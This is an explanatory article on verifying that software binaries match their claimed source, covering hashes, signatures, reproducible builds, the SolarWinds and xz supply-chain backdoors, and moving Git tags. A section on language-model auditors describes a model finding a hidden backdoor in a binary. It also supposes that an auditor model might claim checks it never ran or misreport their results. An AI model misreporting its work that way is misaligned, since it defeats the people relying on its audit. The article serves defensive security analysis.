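# Can language models verify that a binary matches its claimed source?

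## Source code, binaries and the gap between them

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust that other programmers can read. Processors cannot run that text, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions and stores them in a file called the binary. Users usually download only the binary. The claim that it came from a particular source is sometimes printed on the download page, but more often it is just assumed. *Lila* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring rebuilds of published packages, calls this a fundamental trust assumption in the software supply chain. Ron and Monperrus (2026) argue in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* that ordinary compilation gives users no guarantee that the source on offer is the source that was compiled, and that users seldom even know which compiler was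 used.

The file that reaches the user is called an artifact. It may be an executable, a package or a router's firmware image.

### One function in two forms

A small function from Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly*, a chapter of an online textbook, is enough to show the translation. It takes a whole number and gives back that number plus two. In C it looks like this:

```
int adder2(int a) {
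    return a + 2;
}
```

GCC, a widely used C compiler, turns it into fifteen bytes with optimization off. The left column below shows those bytes in hexadecimal. Names that begin with a percent sign are registers, the small storage slots inside the processor.

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | push %rbp | saves the caller's place in memory |
| 48 89 e5 | mov %rsp,%rbp | marks out a working area for this function |
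| 89 7d fc | mov %edi,-0x4(%rbp) | stores the argument, a, in that area |
| 8b 45 fc | mov -0x4(%rbp),%eax | loads it back into a register |
| 83 c0 02 | add $0x2,%eax | adds two |
| 5d | pop %rbp | restores the caller's place |
| c3 | retq | returns, with the answer in %eax |

The binary contains only the left column. A disassembler derives the middle column from it fairly mechanically, since each pattern of bytes encodes a particular instruction.

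Much of this code is bookkeeping, and an optimizing compiler removes most of it. In *Study Notes* (2026), a programmer's worked example with the Clang compiler, a similar function that returns x + y compiles to two instructions and four bytes, 8d 04 37 c3, at the optimization setting -O2. The exact instructions also vary with the compiler's version and the operating system, according to *Dive into Systems*. So one source can give many binaries. Different sources can also give the same binary. Renaming a to price and adding a comment above the function still produces the same fifteen bytes, provided the compiler is not also storing debugging information.

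A decompiler tries to turn a binary's instructions back into something like C. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the binary usually lacks comments, most variable and function names, and much of the type information. Loops and conditionals have become jumps between addresses. Optimization further obscures the original structure, for instance by copying the body of one function into another. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) shows output from Ghidra, a decompiler that the US National Security Agency created, in which a function is named FUN_00130550 and a variable is named bVar49.

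Better tools will not remove the difficulty, because many different sources compile to the same binary, and the binary contains no record of which one the programmer wrote. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey). They also warn that decompilers that use language models can produce clean, natural-looking code that behaves subtly differently from the original program.

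Decompiling the binary and comparing the result with the published source will not settle whether the claim on the download page is true. The two texts will differ even when it is, and a close likeness can hide a small change. For example, changing the byte 02 in adder2 to 03 makes the function add three. Compiling the published source and comparing the result with the binary is more promising, because a compiler given the same source and settings should produce the same bytes, which are easy to compare.

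### Hashes and signatures

The usual tool for comparing bytes is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits however long the file is, and two different files practically never share a value. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), the US government's specification, describes hashes as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its hash was computed. If the hash of a download equals the hash the publisher announced, the user has the file the publisher intended. The match doesn't show where that file came from. It also offers little protection if the hash is on the same web page as the download, since an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other.

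A digital signature also identifies the signer, who uses a private key to compute a signature over the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, lists two uses, detecting unauthorized changes and authenticating the signer, and notes that a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. For software, a certification authority often certifies that a public key belongs to a particular company.

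*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, explains that a valid signature on code establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since. The paper calls the first of these "source authentication", where "source" means the party the file came from, not source code. A company can sign a file that none of its engineers has looked at, and the signature will still verify. The threats listed in the paper include an intrusion into a company's development systems that leads the company to sign malicious code.

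### What correspondence means

Neither tool, then, connects a binary to a source. Stating that connection exactly takes four ingredients. Let S be one particular revision of the source code and B the artifact. Let P be the build process, meaning the sequence of commands that turns source into artifact. Let E be the build environment, which is everything besides the source that affects the output: the compiler, the libraries, the settings, the file paths, sometimes the clock. Then B corresponds to S under P in E if

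P(S, E) = B

where the equals sign means that every byte agrees. This property is source correspondence.

The notation condenses existing definitions. *Idiomatic and Reproducible Software Builds using Containers for Reliable Computing* (2017), a thesis, treats a build as a function acting on source files within an environment. *SoK* (2025), a survey of packages in scripting languages, lists source code, build instructions, build environment and artifacts, and calls the combination reproducible if following the instructions always produces the same artifacts. The standard definition, in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, adds that any party must be able to reproduce them. A stranger can therefore test the equation for a reproducible build by rebuilding from source.

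A claim that a binary matches its source has to use a build environment E that somebody specified in advance. Without E, "the binary of version 3.2" does not identify a single file, as the fifteen-byte and four-byte additions above show. If E could mean whatever was on the build machine that day, a binary built on a machine full of malware would satisfy the equation. If the build depends on something outside E, such as a random number, P(S, E) has no single value and the equation cannot be tested as it stands. Even a specified environment may contain a compiler that inserts malicious code, which needs separate defences.

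A binary can also match its source without anyone being able to show it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) notes that reproducibility takes the source revision, environment and instructions as known, whereas someone verifying a published artifact may start with the artifact alone and must first recover all of these from it and its accompanying data. *SoK* says that reproducibility is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for checking whether somebody tampered with an artifact during its build.

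### Three questions that can fail separately

Suppose a small company distributes a photo viewer. It says the download is version 3.2, built from its public repository, and an outside reviewer has read that version's source and found nothing wrong. Three questions remain: which source the company is claiming, whether the binary matches it, and whether that source is free of deceptive code.

A version label can be moved from one revision to another. The reviewer read the revision that was labeled 3.2 in March. In April a developer fixed a harmless crash and moved the label to the corrected revision. The download matches the April source exactly, and that source is no more malicious than the March source. But the review covers source code that nobody is running, and anyone who rebuilds the March revision will get a binary that doesn't match the download and may suspect an attack.

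Suppose the reviewer has read the correct source and it is clean, but an intruder on the company's build server adds a few instructions to the finished file before it is released. The file then does something that the source does not, even though the company was honest about its source.

In a third version of the story, the label is fixed and the build server is sound, so anyone who rebuilds the viewer gets the published bytes. But the source contains a function, with a name that suggests crash reporting, that copies users' photos to a stranger's server, and the reviewer missed it. The perfect match proves only that the company shipped a faithful translation of the malicious source.

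The attacks that Ron and Monperrus set out to block mostly concern whether a binary was built from its claimed source. They consider an adversary who alters the source on its way into the compiler, one who swaps the compiler, and one who edits the output. Their method links a binary to a stated source and compiler, but people still have to read the source to decide whether to trust it.

### SolarWinds, 2020

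A real build-server intrusion affected Orion, a network management product that SolarWinds sells. In December 2020, the security firm FireEye disclosed in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that official Orion updates contained a backdoor, which it named SUNBURST. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators. It could then transfer and run files, profile the machine, reboot it and disable services. FireEye later attributed the operation to the hacking group APT29.

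CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of the malware on a SolarWinds build server, explains how the backdoor got into Orion. The malware, also called SUNSPOT, looked every second for a running copy of MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build program. When it found one, it read the program's memory to check whether the build was for Orion. If so, it saved a copy of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced the file with a doctored version before the compiler read it. After the build finished, it restored the original.

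The attackers took care to avoid build errors, since a failed build would have led developers to investigate. Before replacing a file, SUNSPOT compared its hash with a predetermined value, probably to confirm that the modified version would still be compatible. The inserted code also disabled compiler warnings around itself to keep them out of the build logs.

SolarWinds reported after its own investigation that the attackers had not modified its source code repository. They had tested the injection in October 2019, and the company released builds containing the backdoor between March and June 2020. FireEye found that the infected component carried a SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded affected versions, but the company estimated that the attackers used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of them.

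In the notation above, the compiler worked correctly on the wrong input. It received a source S′ that existed for a few minutes on one machine, and SolarWinds signed P(S′, E) as though it were P(S, E). Neither reviewing the code in the repository nor checking the signature would have revealed the change. David Wheeler's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (Linux Foundation, 2021) reviews the standard advice and finds that installing only signed software did not help, while installing the latest update delivered the attack. The one strong countermeasure Wheeler knew of was for independent organizations to rebuild the software and compare the results. Orion's source was closed, so no outsider could have done this without the company's cooperation. SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this check, building its software in three separate environments with different credentials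 and comparing the results.

### A language model as the auditor

Rebuilding software and reading machine code both take skill and patience, which is why people have begun to give this work to language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it. It can only write text by itself, but when it is given tools, the surrounding software runs the commands it writes and returns the output as text, and the model then writes the next command. An auditor model is a language model, usually with such tools, that someone has asked to judge an artifact. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes one design, a "virtual auditor" that inspects private code repositories from inside protected hardware.

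An experiment by Grabowski and colleagues illustrates the loop. They hid a backdoor in lighttpd, a web server, so that it would run any command placed in an undocumented field of a web request. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the compiled program, a disassembler and decompilers, but no source code. The model first searched the files for suspicious words such as "shell" and "backdoor", without success. It then listed the system functions that each library used and found popen, which runs shell commands. Using a tool called Radare2, it traced the call to a function named li_check_debug_header. It decompiled that function, recognized what it did, and checked that the rest of the program called it. The search took less than five minutes.

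At each step, an ordinary program analyzed the file, and the model interpreted the output and decided what to run next. The task also differed from checking a binary against its source, because the model had no claimed source and was looking directly for malicious code in the binary.

Someone with an artifact and its claimed source could put all three questions to such a model. The model might rebuild the program and compare hashes, read the disassembly alongside the source, or form an opinion by reasoning alone, but in each case it returns a written answer. How much that answer should count depends partly on whether the model can identify the source, tell whether the binary follows from it, and detect dishonest source code. The reader also needs to know whether the model ran the checks it describes and reported their results accurately. The remaining question is which checks a fixed program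 or another party must run, with results that reach the decision without passing through the model.

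## Rebuilding the program and comparing the bytes

A rebuild tests whether running the build process P on the source S in the environment E produces the artifact B, written P(S, E) = B. It does not show whether the source is trustworthy.

### How a rebuild works

Debian, a Linux distribution that compiles tens of thousands of packages for its users, has the most developed version of this check. When one of its build machines compiles a package, it also writes a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact version of every package the build depended on, along with the processor architecture and the build flags. A rebuilder, meaning a party that builds published software again from source, can then work through these steps:

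1. Fetch the source revision that the package claims.
2. Recreate the environment from the .buildinfo file, installing the compiler and libraries in the versions listed there and not in today's.
3. Run the same build commands.
4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result and of the package that Debian distributes.
5. Compare the two hashes. If they differ, open both files with a tool such as diffoscope, which unpacks them layer by layer and shows where they diverge.

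A program called rebuilderd automates the work. In its February report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes it as a server that monitors a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce them. Debian's results are public at reproduce.debian.net. In the conference talk *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) explains that rebuilderd passes each package to a chain of Debian tools, the last of which builds it in an isolated area of the machine. Arch Linux and Fedora also have rebuilderd instances, and OpenWrt, whose firmware runs on home routers, has had one since July 2026, according to Reproducible Builds (2026).

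A single match shows that a rebuilder can reproduce this artifact, but not that every build in E would give the same bytes, which nobody can establish by testing. *SoK* (2025), the survey of scripting-language packages, describes the usual substitute, "adversarial rebuilding", in which developers build the package several times, deliberately changing the clock, path, language settings and other conditions, to see whether the output changes. One tool for this, disorderfs, shuffles the order in which a directory lists its files.

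Debian runs two kinds of test. One deliberately varies the build environment, which Paul Gevers (2026), of Debian's release team, calls a stress test. The other, on reproduce.debian.net, is easier to pass because it copies the original environment, but Gevers argues that it matters more to users because it checks the binaries they run.

### Why the same source gives different bytes

Levsen lists the common reasons for a mismatch as timestamps, repeated six times for emphasis, then build paths, then everything else. Five causes account for many mismatches.

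| Cause | How it gets into the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the program or the archive around it | Use a fixed date that belongs to the source |
| Paths | The compiler stores the directory it worked in, such as /home/alice/viewer | Build in an agreed directory, or have the compiler replace the path |
| File order | The file system lists a directory's files in its own order, and the archive keeps that order | Sort the names first |
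| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once and add their output in whatever order they finish | Sort the output before writing it |
| Randomness | A tool makes up a random identifier, or reads through a table whose order changes from run to run | Derive the identifier from the content, and sort the table |

None of these has to change what the program does. But a hash comparison fails if even one byte differs, and one difference often produces another. A Python package, for example, contains a file named RECORD that lists the hashes of the package's other files. Dietrich and White (2026) point out in *No Snake Oil* that a change to any of those files therefore changes RECORD too.

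A small build shows the effect of a timestamp. The following command writes one character, the number of the day of the week (Monday is 1), to a file named stamp.

```
printf %s "$(date -u +%u)" > stamp
```

Suppose a build script writes the day of the week to a file as a number. The publisher runs it on Monday 4 May 2026 and gets a file that contains 1. A rebuilder runs it on Tuesday and gets a file that contains 2. The two files have different hashes, even though the source and tools are the same and nobody has tampered with anything.

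The standard repair is an environment variable named SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. It contains a date as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and build tools that support it use that date in place of the clock. Suppose the source was last changed on Wednesday 29 April. The publisher sets the variable to 1777420800, which is midnight on that day in universal time, and changes the command to read it:

```
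printf %s "$(date -u -d @$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH +%u)" > stamp
```

Both parties now get a file that contains 3.

| | Publisher, Monday | Rebuilder, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: content | 1 | 2 |
| Clock: SHA-256 begins | 6b86b273 | d4735e3a |
| Fixed date: content | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed date: SHA-256 begins | 4e074085 | 4e074085 |

The repair in effect moves the date from the uncontrolled surroundings into E, where a rebuilder can copy it. GCC and many other tools support the variable, but a tool that ignores it will still write the current time.

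Such fixes can change the results for a whole software collection. *SoK* reports an experiment by Benedetti and colleagues, who sampled 4,000 packages from each of several ecosystems and built them under varied conditions. None of the Ruby packages was reproducible at first, but setting SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH raised the share to 97.1%. Setting the variable alone left Python at its initial 12.2%, but a patch that also made file permissions predictable raised the share to 98%. These figures somewhat overstate reproducibility, because the experiment ran only each package manager's own packing command, and many projects, especially in JavaScript, transform their code in a separate step beforehand.

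Container images, which bundle a program with most of the operating system around it, are harder to reproduce. Oreofe Solarin's study of 2,000 code repositories, which Reproducible Builds summarizes, found that only 56% produced an image and that 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes. After changes to the build configuration, 78.7% were still unreproducible.

When the build itself is hard to fix, developers sometimes overwrite the parts of the file that vary between builds after building it. Debian's tool for this, strip-nondeterminism, can erase a stray date, but it can't correct for two builds that downloaded different versions of a library.

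### What a match proves

Suppose the publisher of the photo viewer distributes a file B, and a rebuilder produces a file with the same hash, and therefore the same bytes. Concluding from this match that B came from the claimed source without tampering requires three premises.

The rebuild must use the claimed source. If the rebuilder checks out the wrong revision, or downloads a source archive that the intruder has also altered, a match shows only that the binary corresponds to that other source. SolarWinds could have rebuilt Orion from the altered InventoryManager.cs and obtained a perfect match. Finding the right revision is often difficult because version labels can be moved from one revision to another.

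A rebuild can also reproduce a malicious file if the rebuilder and the original builder started from the same infected system image or fetched a library from the same hijacked server. In an abstract that Reproducible Builds (2026) reprints in its June report, Muto and Suzaki warn that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build unnoticed. They propose recording which files the original build actually read, so that others can check its inputs without rebuilding.

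Finally, the rebuilder must have run a real build, compared its output with the file that users receive, and reported the true result. A lazy rebuilder could download B, hash it twice and announce a match, and the announcement would look the same as one based on a real build. Users who rebuild the program themselves don't have to trust anyone else on this point, though they still depend on their own machines.

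If all three premises hold, they strongly support the conclusion, because any edit an intruder made to the publisher's file after compilation would make its bytes differ from those of a clean build.

A mismatch is much weaker evidence. Dietrich and White write the expectation behind rebuilding as

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

so that equal sources should give equal packages. If this always held, two different packages would prove that the sources differed. But it fails whenever a timestamp or a newer compiler gets into the output. In their experiment on Python packages, one rebuilding tool produced 5,544 packages whose hashes differed from the published ones. If a single one of those differences came from an attack, a reviewer would have to find it among 5,543 others. Dietrich and White expect engineers who receive that many false alarms to start ignoring them. Some rebuilders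 therefore accept certain harmless differences, which requires a rule for deciding what is harmless.

A mismatch is more informative when nearly all packages match. A package that has reproduced for years and suddenly stops is worth investigating, even if the cause is usually just a date that differs between builds.

### What more rebuilders add

Additional rebuilders mainly strengthen the second and third premises. Suppose an attacker controls the publisher's build server and has a 1% chance of also controlling any given rebuilder. If the rebuilders are independent, the attacker's chance of controlling three of them is 0.01³, or one in a million.

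The calculation changes if the rebuilders have something in common. Let p be the chance that the attacker controls a given rebuilder, n the number of rebuilders, and q the chance that the attacker has compromised a component they all use, such as the compiler. The chance that every rebuilder confirms the malicious file is then

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If p is 1% and q is 0.1%, three rebuilders fail together about once in a thousand cases. A hundred rebuilders would fail together about as often, because q doesn't depend on n. These percentages are invented, but whatever the values, adding rebuilders can't bring the joint failure rate below q.

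Bit-for-bit comparison makes q hard to reduce. To get the same bytes, every Debian rebuilder installs the compiler version listed in the .buildinfo file, normally as a ready-made binary from Debian's own archive. Rebuilders can have different owners, hardware and countries, which protects against an intruder on one server or a dishonest operator, but not against a malicious compiler that they all install.

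Few independent operators run rebuilders. Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Levsen, who works on Debian's, urged others to set up more, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me"? Reproducible Builds reports that IzzyOnDroid, a repository of Android apps, added an independent builder in June 2026, so some of its apps can now have more than one confirmation. The same report describes a demonstration in which a Debian system installs only packages that enough rebuilders have confirmed.

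*Lila* spreads the work further, among users of the Nix package manager. After each build, software on the participant's machine signs a report linking the hash of the build recipe to the hashes of the output files. A trial version collected more than 150,000 reports. One central server still gathers and serves them, which the paper acknowledges is a weakness, though each report carries its builder's signature.

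### How far practice has come

In Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible. On 9 May 2026 the release team made reproducibility a condition of entry to "testing", the branch that becomes the next stable release. According to the announcement, *bits from the release team*, the software that moves packages into testing now blocks new packages that the rebuilders cannot reproduce and updates that make a package already in testing unreproducible.

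The next release is Debian 14, known as forky. Levsen's slides from the day the rule took effect give forky's rates on reproduce.debian.net. For ordinary 64-bit PCs, 97.2% of packages reproduced, and the failures came from 512 source packages. For packages that are the same on every kind of processor, the rate was 98.3%. Two days later, *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reported 23,731 successes and 414 failures among these processor-independent packages. Rates for two less common processor types were near 91%. On the separate stress test, Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages for 64-bit PCs as reproducible and 3.3% as not reproducible. Most of the rest failed to build.

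The word "mandatory" in Rudra's title slightly overstates the rule. Packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible may stay for now, and the release team does not yet consider the fault serious enough to remove them. Gevers adds that maintainers can ask for an exception by filing a bug that explains why they cannot fix the problem. The team can also put whole groups of packages on an allowlist, as it has done with the small packages that the Debian installer uses, and can disregard results from particular processor types. Levsen says that "100% reproducible is a political decision and nothing technical."

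Nix does nearly as well, reaching a rate of up to 93% in 2024, according to a study summarized by Reproducible Builds. The programming language Go has gone further for its own toolchain, the compiler and related programs that developers download. Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, building the toolchain produces the same bytes whatever operating system or processor the builder uses. The Go team removed ten causes of variation to achieve this. It now publishes nightly rebuilds, and Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 toolchain builds, all of which matched. A rebuilder of Go doesn't have to imitate the publisher's machine, so E is smaller and the rebuilder and publisher share less that an attacker could corrupt. Programs written in Go lose some of this advantage if they include C code, because the build then depends on the local C compiler.

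These projects control their own build systems, whereas PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, mostly accepts finished files from package maintainers. To test what outsiders can reproduce there, Dietrich and White took up to five recent releases of each of 2,447 popular packages and set aside those with compiled components, which left 10,449 releases in pure Python. They tried to rebuild each release with two automatic tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild.

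Macaron produced a package for 68.0% of the 10,449 releases and oss-rebuild for 56.5%. The package was identical to the published file in 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's. Each tool therefore reproduced about one in ten of all the releases.

Most of the variation came from small descriptive files inside the package, such as one that names the packaging tool and its version. Compilation can't explain it, since these releases contain no compiled code. Macaron's rebuilds failed most often because it could not find the source repository, which accounted for 41.9% of its failures. With oss-rebuild, 29.0% of failures occurred while it was selecting a published package to compare against, and another 23.4% were builds that ran but produced no package. Many other rebuilds failed because build dependencies were unavailable. Debian's rebuilders read the environment from a file,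 but these tools had to infer it, so the low rates partly reflect wrong guesses. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how many PyPI packages have been tampered with.

Rebuilding a program also gets harder as it ages. F-Droid is a catalogue of open-source Android apps that compiles them from source. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions, published from September 2018 onwards, that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. To recreate the old conditions, they prepared four generations of Debian build machines and chose one for each app by its publication date. They rebuilt 15,831 versions (83.7%), and 94% of those were still identical to the original.

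| Experiment | Releases tried | Rebuilt | Identical, of those rebuilt | Identical, of all tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, macaron | 10,449 | 68.0% | 15.4% | about 10% |
| PyPI, oss-rebuild | 10,449 | 56.5% | 19.1% | about 11% |
| F-Droid | 18,904 | 83.7% | 94% | about 79% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the F-Droid sample contained only versions that had already passed. It left out 16,263 that had failed and many more that had no test result, so it measures how often versions that once passed later fail. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failed rebuilds, and in another 10% the app's own source code was no longer available. Rebuilds of older versions failed more often, but when a build did run, the version's age made little difference to whether the bytes matched.

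The same study found that when F-Droid retested thousands of old packages in 2021, every app version from before 2018 came out as unreproducible, including ones that had passed earlier. Nanni and colleagues suspect that an update to the testing tools caused part of the drop. It is therefore best to rebuild a binary soon after release, while the libraries are still online, and to keep the result. Five years later, it may no longer be possible for anyone to run the test.

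### Is the guarantee worth having?

Some security specialists doubt that reproducible builds help users much. The best-known is Tavis Ormandy, who made the case in a 2020 blog post, *You don't need reproducible builds*. He argues that users who install a vendor's program already have to trust the vendor's source code, since hardly any of them will read it. Instead of tampering with the build, a vendor who wanted to attack them could put a deliberate flaw in the source, disguised as an ordinary mistake, and the program would still reproduce perfectly. Users who trust the vendor can install what it signs. Critics also ask why anyone who has rebuilt a program would still want the vendor's copy.

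The Reproducible Builds project concedes part of this. According to Levsen's slides, insecure software remains insecure when somebody builds it reproducibly, and the technique is one building block among several. The project replies that the objection treats the vendor and the vendor's build machine as one party. Its monthly reports give the purpose as catching flaws introduced during compilation, by letting several third parties reach a consensus on whether somebody compromised a build. An honest vendor can be the victim of such a compromise, and Levsen says that even the people who build binaries do not really know whether they correspond to the source.

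SolarWinds supports the reply more than the objection, because its customers were right to think that the company meant them no harm, but the signed update was still malicious. Not every user has to rebuild the program, since one rebuilder who publishes a mismatch can warn everyone else, including the vendor.

Ormandy's argument is harder to answer when the vendor is dishonest. Reproducibility forces such a vendor to put the attack in the published source, where it stays for anyone to find, and makes it riskier to send a special binary to one targeted user. But this helps only if someone competent examines the source, and the vendor of a closed program like Orion can prevent that.

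Making builds reproducible also takes a lot of effort. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed reproducibility bugs in Debian alone, the product of more than a decade's work. Some of this work has had unplanned benefits. In 2025, developers of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, investigated why one of its files had stopped being reproducible. The cause was a security fault in AppArmor, the component that limits what each program on the system may do (Reproducible Builds, 2025).

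## Identifying the source that is being claimed

A rebuilder first has to fetch the claimed source, but the claim is often too vague to identify the exact files. The photo viewer's download page might give a web address, a version number or a link to an archive, and each can lead to different code.

### Five ways to name a source

Most open-source projects keep their code in Git, a program that records changes to a set of files. A repository contains the project's whole recorded history. Each recorded state of the files is a commit, which Git identifies by a hash computed from the files, the earlier commits and details such as the author and date. A tag is a readable name, such as v3.2, that points to a commit. Many maintainers also upload a release archive, a compressed file containing the source code they want others to build. Debian and other Linux distributions add their own build instructions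 and patches to that archive to make a source package.

| Name given | What it identifies | Can it change after publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository address | A project's whole history | Yes. Commits arrive daily, and owners can move or delete the repository |
| Commit hash | One exact state of the files | No, though the commit can disappear from the server |
| Tag | Whichever commit the name points to now | Yes |
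| Release archive | One uploaded file | Whoever controls the server can replace it, but a hash recorded earlier exposes the swap |
| Source package | An archive plus a distribution's additions | A changed package normally gets a new version number, and signed checksums expose a silent swap |

The archive and the tag for the same version may contain different files. Some projects' archives are plain snapshots of the repository, while others are built with `make dist` and include generated scripts (Eigler, 2024). GitHub also offers an automatic "Source Code" archive alongside whatever the maintainers uploaded. The maintainers of vdirsyncer, a program that synchronizes calendars, warn packagers not to confuse this archive with the uploaded one, because the automatic archive lacks some metadata and will not build.

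### Tags that move

Git's documentation advises maintainers to issue a new version number instead of reusing a published tag, but Git doesn't enforce this. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, compared successive snapshots of public repositories in Software Heritage, an archive of source code. They found 10.2 million tag alterations between February 2016 and October 2025, in 0.41% of the repositories they could check. About 94% were deletions, which cause a visible failure. In the other 626,008 cases, the tag kept its name but its target changed, and 68% of those changes altered the files themselves. These figures are minimums because the snapshots miss some alterations. The snapshots also don't show why tags were changed, and most of the changes may be harmless.

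Attackers sometimes move tags. In March 2025, they took over tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that many projects run automatically when they test code on GitHub. In a copy of its repository, Rapaport and colleagues saw 346 tags move on 14 March to a single malicious commit, whose code wrote passwords and other secrets into log files. All but a few of those tags had not moved for at least 148 days. A project that requested the program by tag got the malicious code at its next run, while one that had recorded a commit hash still got the old code.

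Nix records the expected hash of the source alongside the tag. The same study found 32 Nix packages that referred to an altered tag. Seven of them no longer built without Nix's stored copies, four because the tag was gone and three because the files no longer matched the recorded hash. The build fails in these cases, so users lose the package but don't silently receive different code. Since August 2025, GitHub has let maintainers lock a release's tag and files, but the setting is off by default.

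A claim therefore needs a commit hash or an archive hash to specify S in P(S, E) = B. The xz case shows that it matters which one a rebuilder uses.

### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on most Linux systems. In March 2024, Freund, a developer, investigated why remote logins on some Debian machines were using so much processor time and taking about half a second longer than normal. He traced the delay to malicious code in xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

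The attacker had split the backdoor in two. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files that none of the tests in 5.6.0 used. These files did nothing without a line of code that was only in the release archives, in a build script named build-to-host.m4. The repository did not use this script, and the original version, which comes from another project, lacks the malicious line. The archives that GitHub generates automatically didn't contain that line either.

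When someone prepared to compile xz from the release archive, that line started a hidden script, which altered the build instructions to unpack more code from the test files. This code checked that it was running on 64-bit x86 Linux with GCC and the GNU linker, and that the build was for one of the two main Linux package formats, Debian or RPM. If so, it added precompiled machine code to liblzma. On distributions whose login server loads liblzma, that machine code intercepted the function that checks login keys.

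A faithful rebuild would have reproduced all of this. Debian's rebuilders build a Debian package from the source package, which includes the release archive, so they would have met the hidden script's conditions and their hashes could have matched. Rebuilding from the repository would have produced a clean library and a mismatch, as would compiling the archive by hand outside a package build. Freund suspected that the attacker had made the script require a package build to hinder investigators.

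Earlier attacks on release archives were simpler. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) recall in *Not In My Git Yard* that in 2010 and 2011 attackers broke into the servers that distributed the file-transfer programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd and uploaded backdoored releases. Anyone who entered ":)" as a user name in the altered vsFTPd got full control of the machine. With xz, the intruder could also write to the repository. Freund concluded that the committer was either directly involved or had a severely compromised computer, and thought the latter less likely.

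One packager wrote on a Debian (2024) mailing list that they usually compared the archive with the repository, had assumed that others' tools did too, and had just learned otherwise. According to another message on the list, the attack would have failed if packagers had either deleted and regenerated the script or compared it with the Git version. Regenerating it would have removed the backdoor, and comparing it would have shown the difference.

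The second way works only if someone notices the difference that matters. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, a blog post, reports that archives typically differ from their repositories by many generated files and copies of other projects' code, and calls auditing them "hard and boring work for humans". The xz script looked like another of these files.

A fixed rule can do better than a tired reader here. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that limits which files each stage of a build may open. Its authors set a rule that the compile stage of xz must not read the test file directory. When they built the compromised version, Foreman identified both malicious files. They chose the rule knowing how the attack worked, but it is reasonable for most programs, since compiling seldom requires test data.

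### How often tools find the right source

Automatic rebuilding tools have to identify the source for thousands of packages, often from poor clues. *PyRadar* (2024) found that metadata led to a repository for 72.1% of PyPI releases. Looking up the hashes of a package's Python files in a large index of public code worked for 90.2% of the packages in its dataset, and 97% of the answers were correct. A rebuilding tool must then find the right commit within the repository.

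In their PyPI study, Dietrich and White compared the repositories and commits that macaron and oss-rebuild chose for the 5,066 releases that both tools rebuilt. The tools agreed on both repository and commit for 96.3% of these releases. Some disagreements were harmless. For the package alabaster, the tools gave two addresses that lead to the same project, because it had moved.

The two tools can agree and still be wrong, because both rely on package descriptions and on matching version numbers to commits. So the study also compared each tool's source with the published package. For every Python file in the package, it looked for the corresponding file in the source, stripped comments and formatting from both, and compared hashes. All the files matched for 83.9% of macaron's 7,106 rebuilt releases and 93.8% of oss-rebuild's 5,908. A mismatch does not prove that the tool chose the wrong commit,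 because builds can legitimately rewrite files. The test also covers only the Python files that reach the user, so it would miss a malicious build script like the one in xz if the script left those files unchanged.

A well-documented source can still be wrong, as happened with version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library. Oss-rebuild followed the 1.5.2 tag, while macaron used a signed build record that named the commit that had started the release process. That process then made another commit, which changed the version number from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, so macaron built the earlier commit without error and produced freezegun 1.5.1. The record was accurate about what had triggered the release, and macaron's developers have since corrected how the tool interprets it.

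Tags do worse when a reviewer needs the exact commit behind an archive. A paper on a tool named VCAligner (abstract reprinted by Reproducible Builds) covers 2,984 popular PyPI packages. Methods based on tags appeared to work for 85% of them and failed for 15%, and those failures left more than 10.3 million commits to audit. VCAligner indexes the contents of files throughout a repository's history and looks for the commit that best fits the archive, without using tags. This cut the total to under 65,000 commits. It also sorts the remaining discrepancies into files that the repository lacks ("Path Phantoms"), which would include the xz script, and files whose contents differ ("Blob Phantoms").

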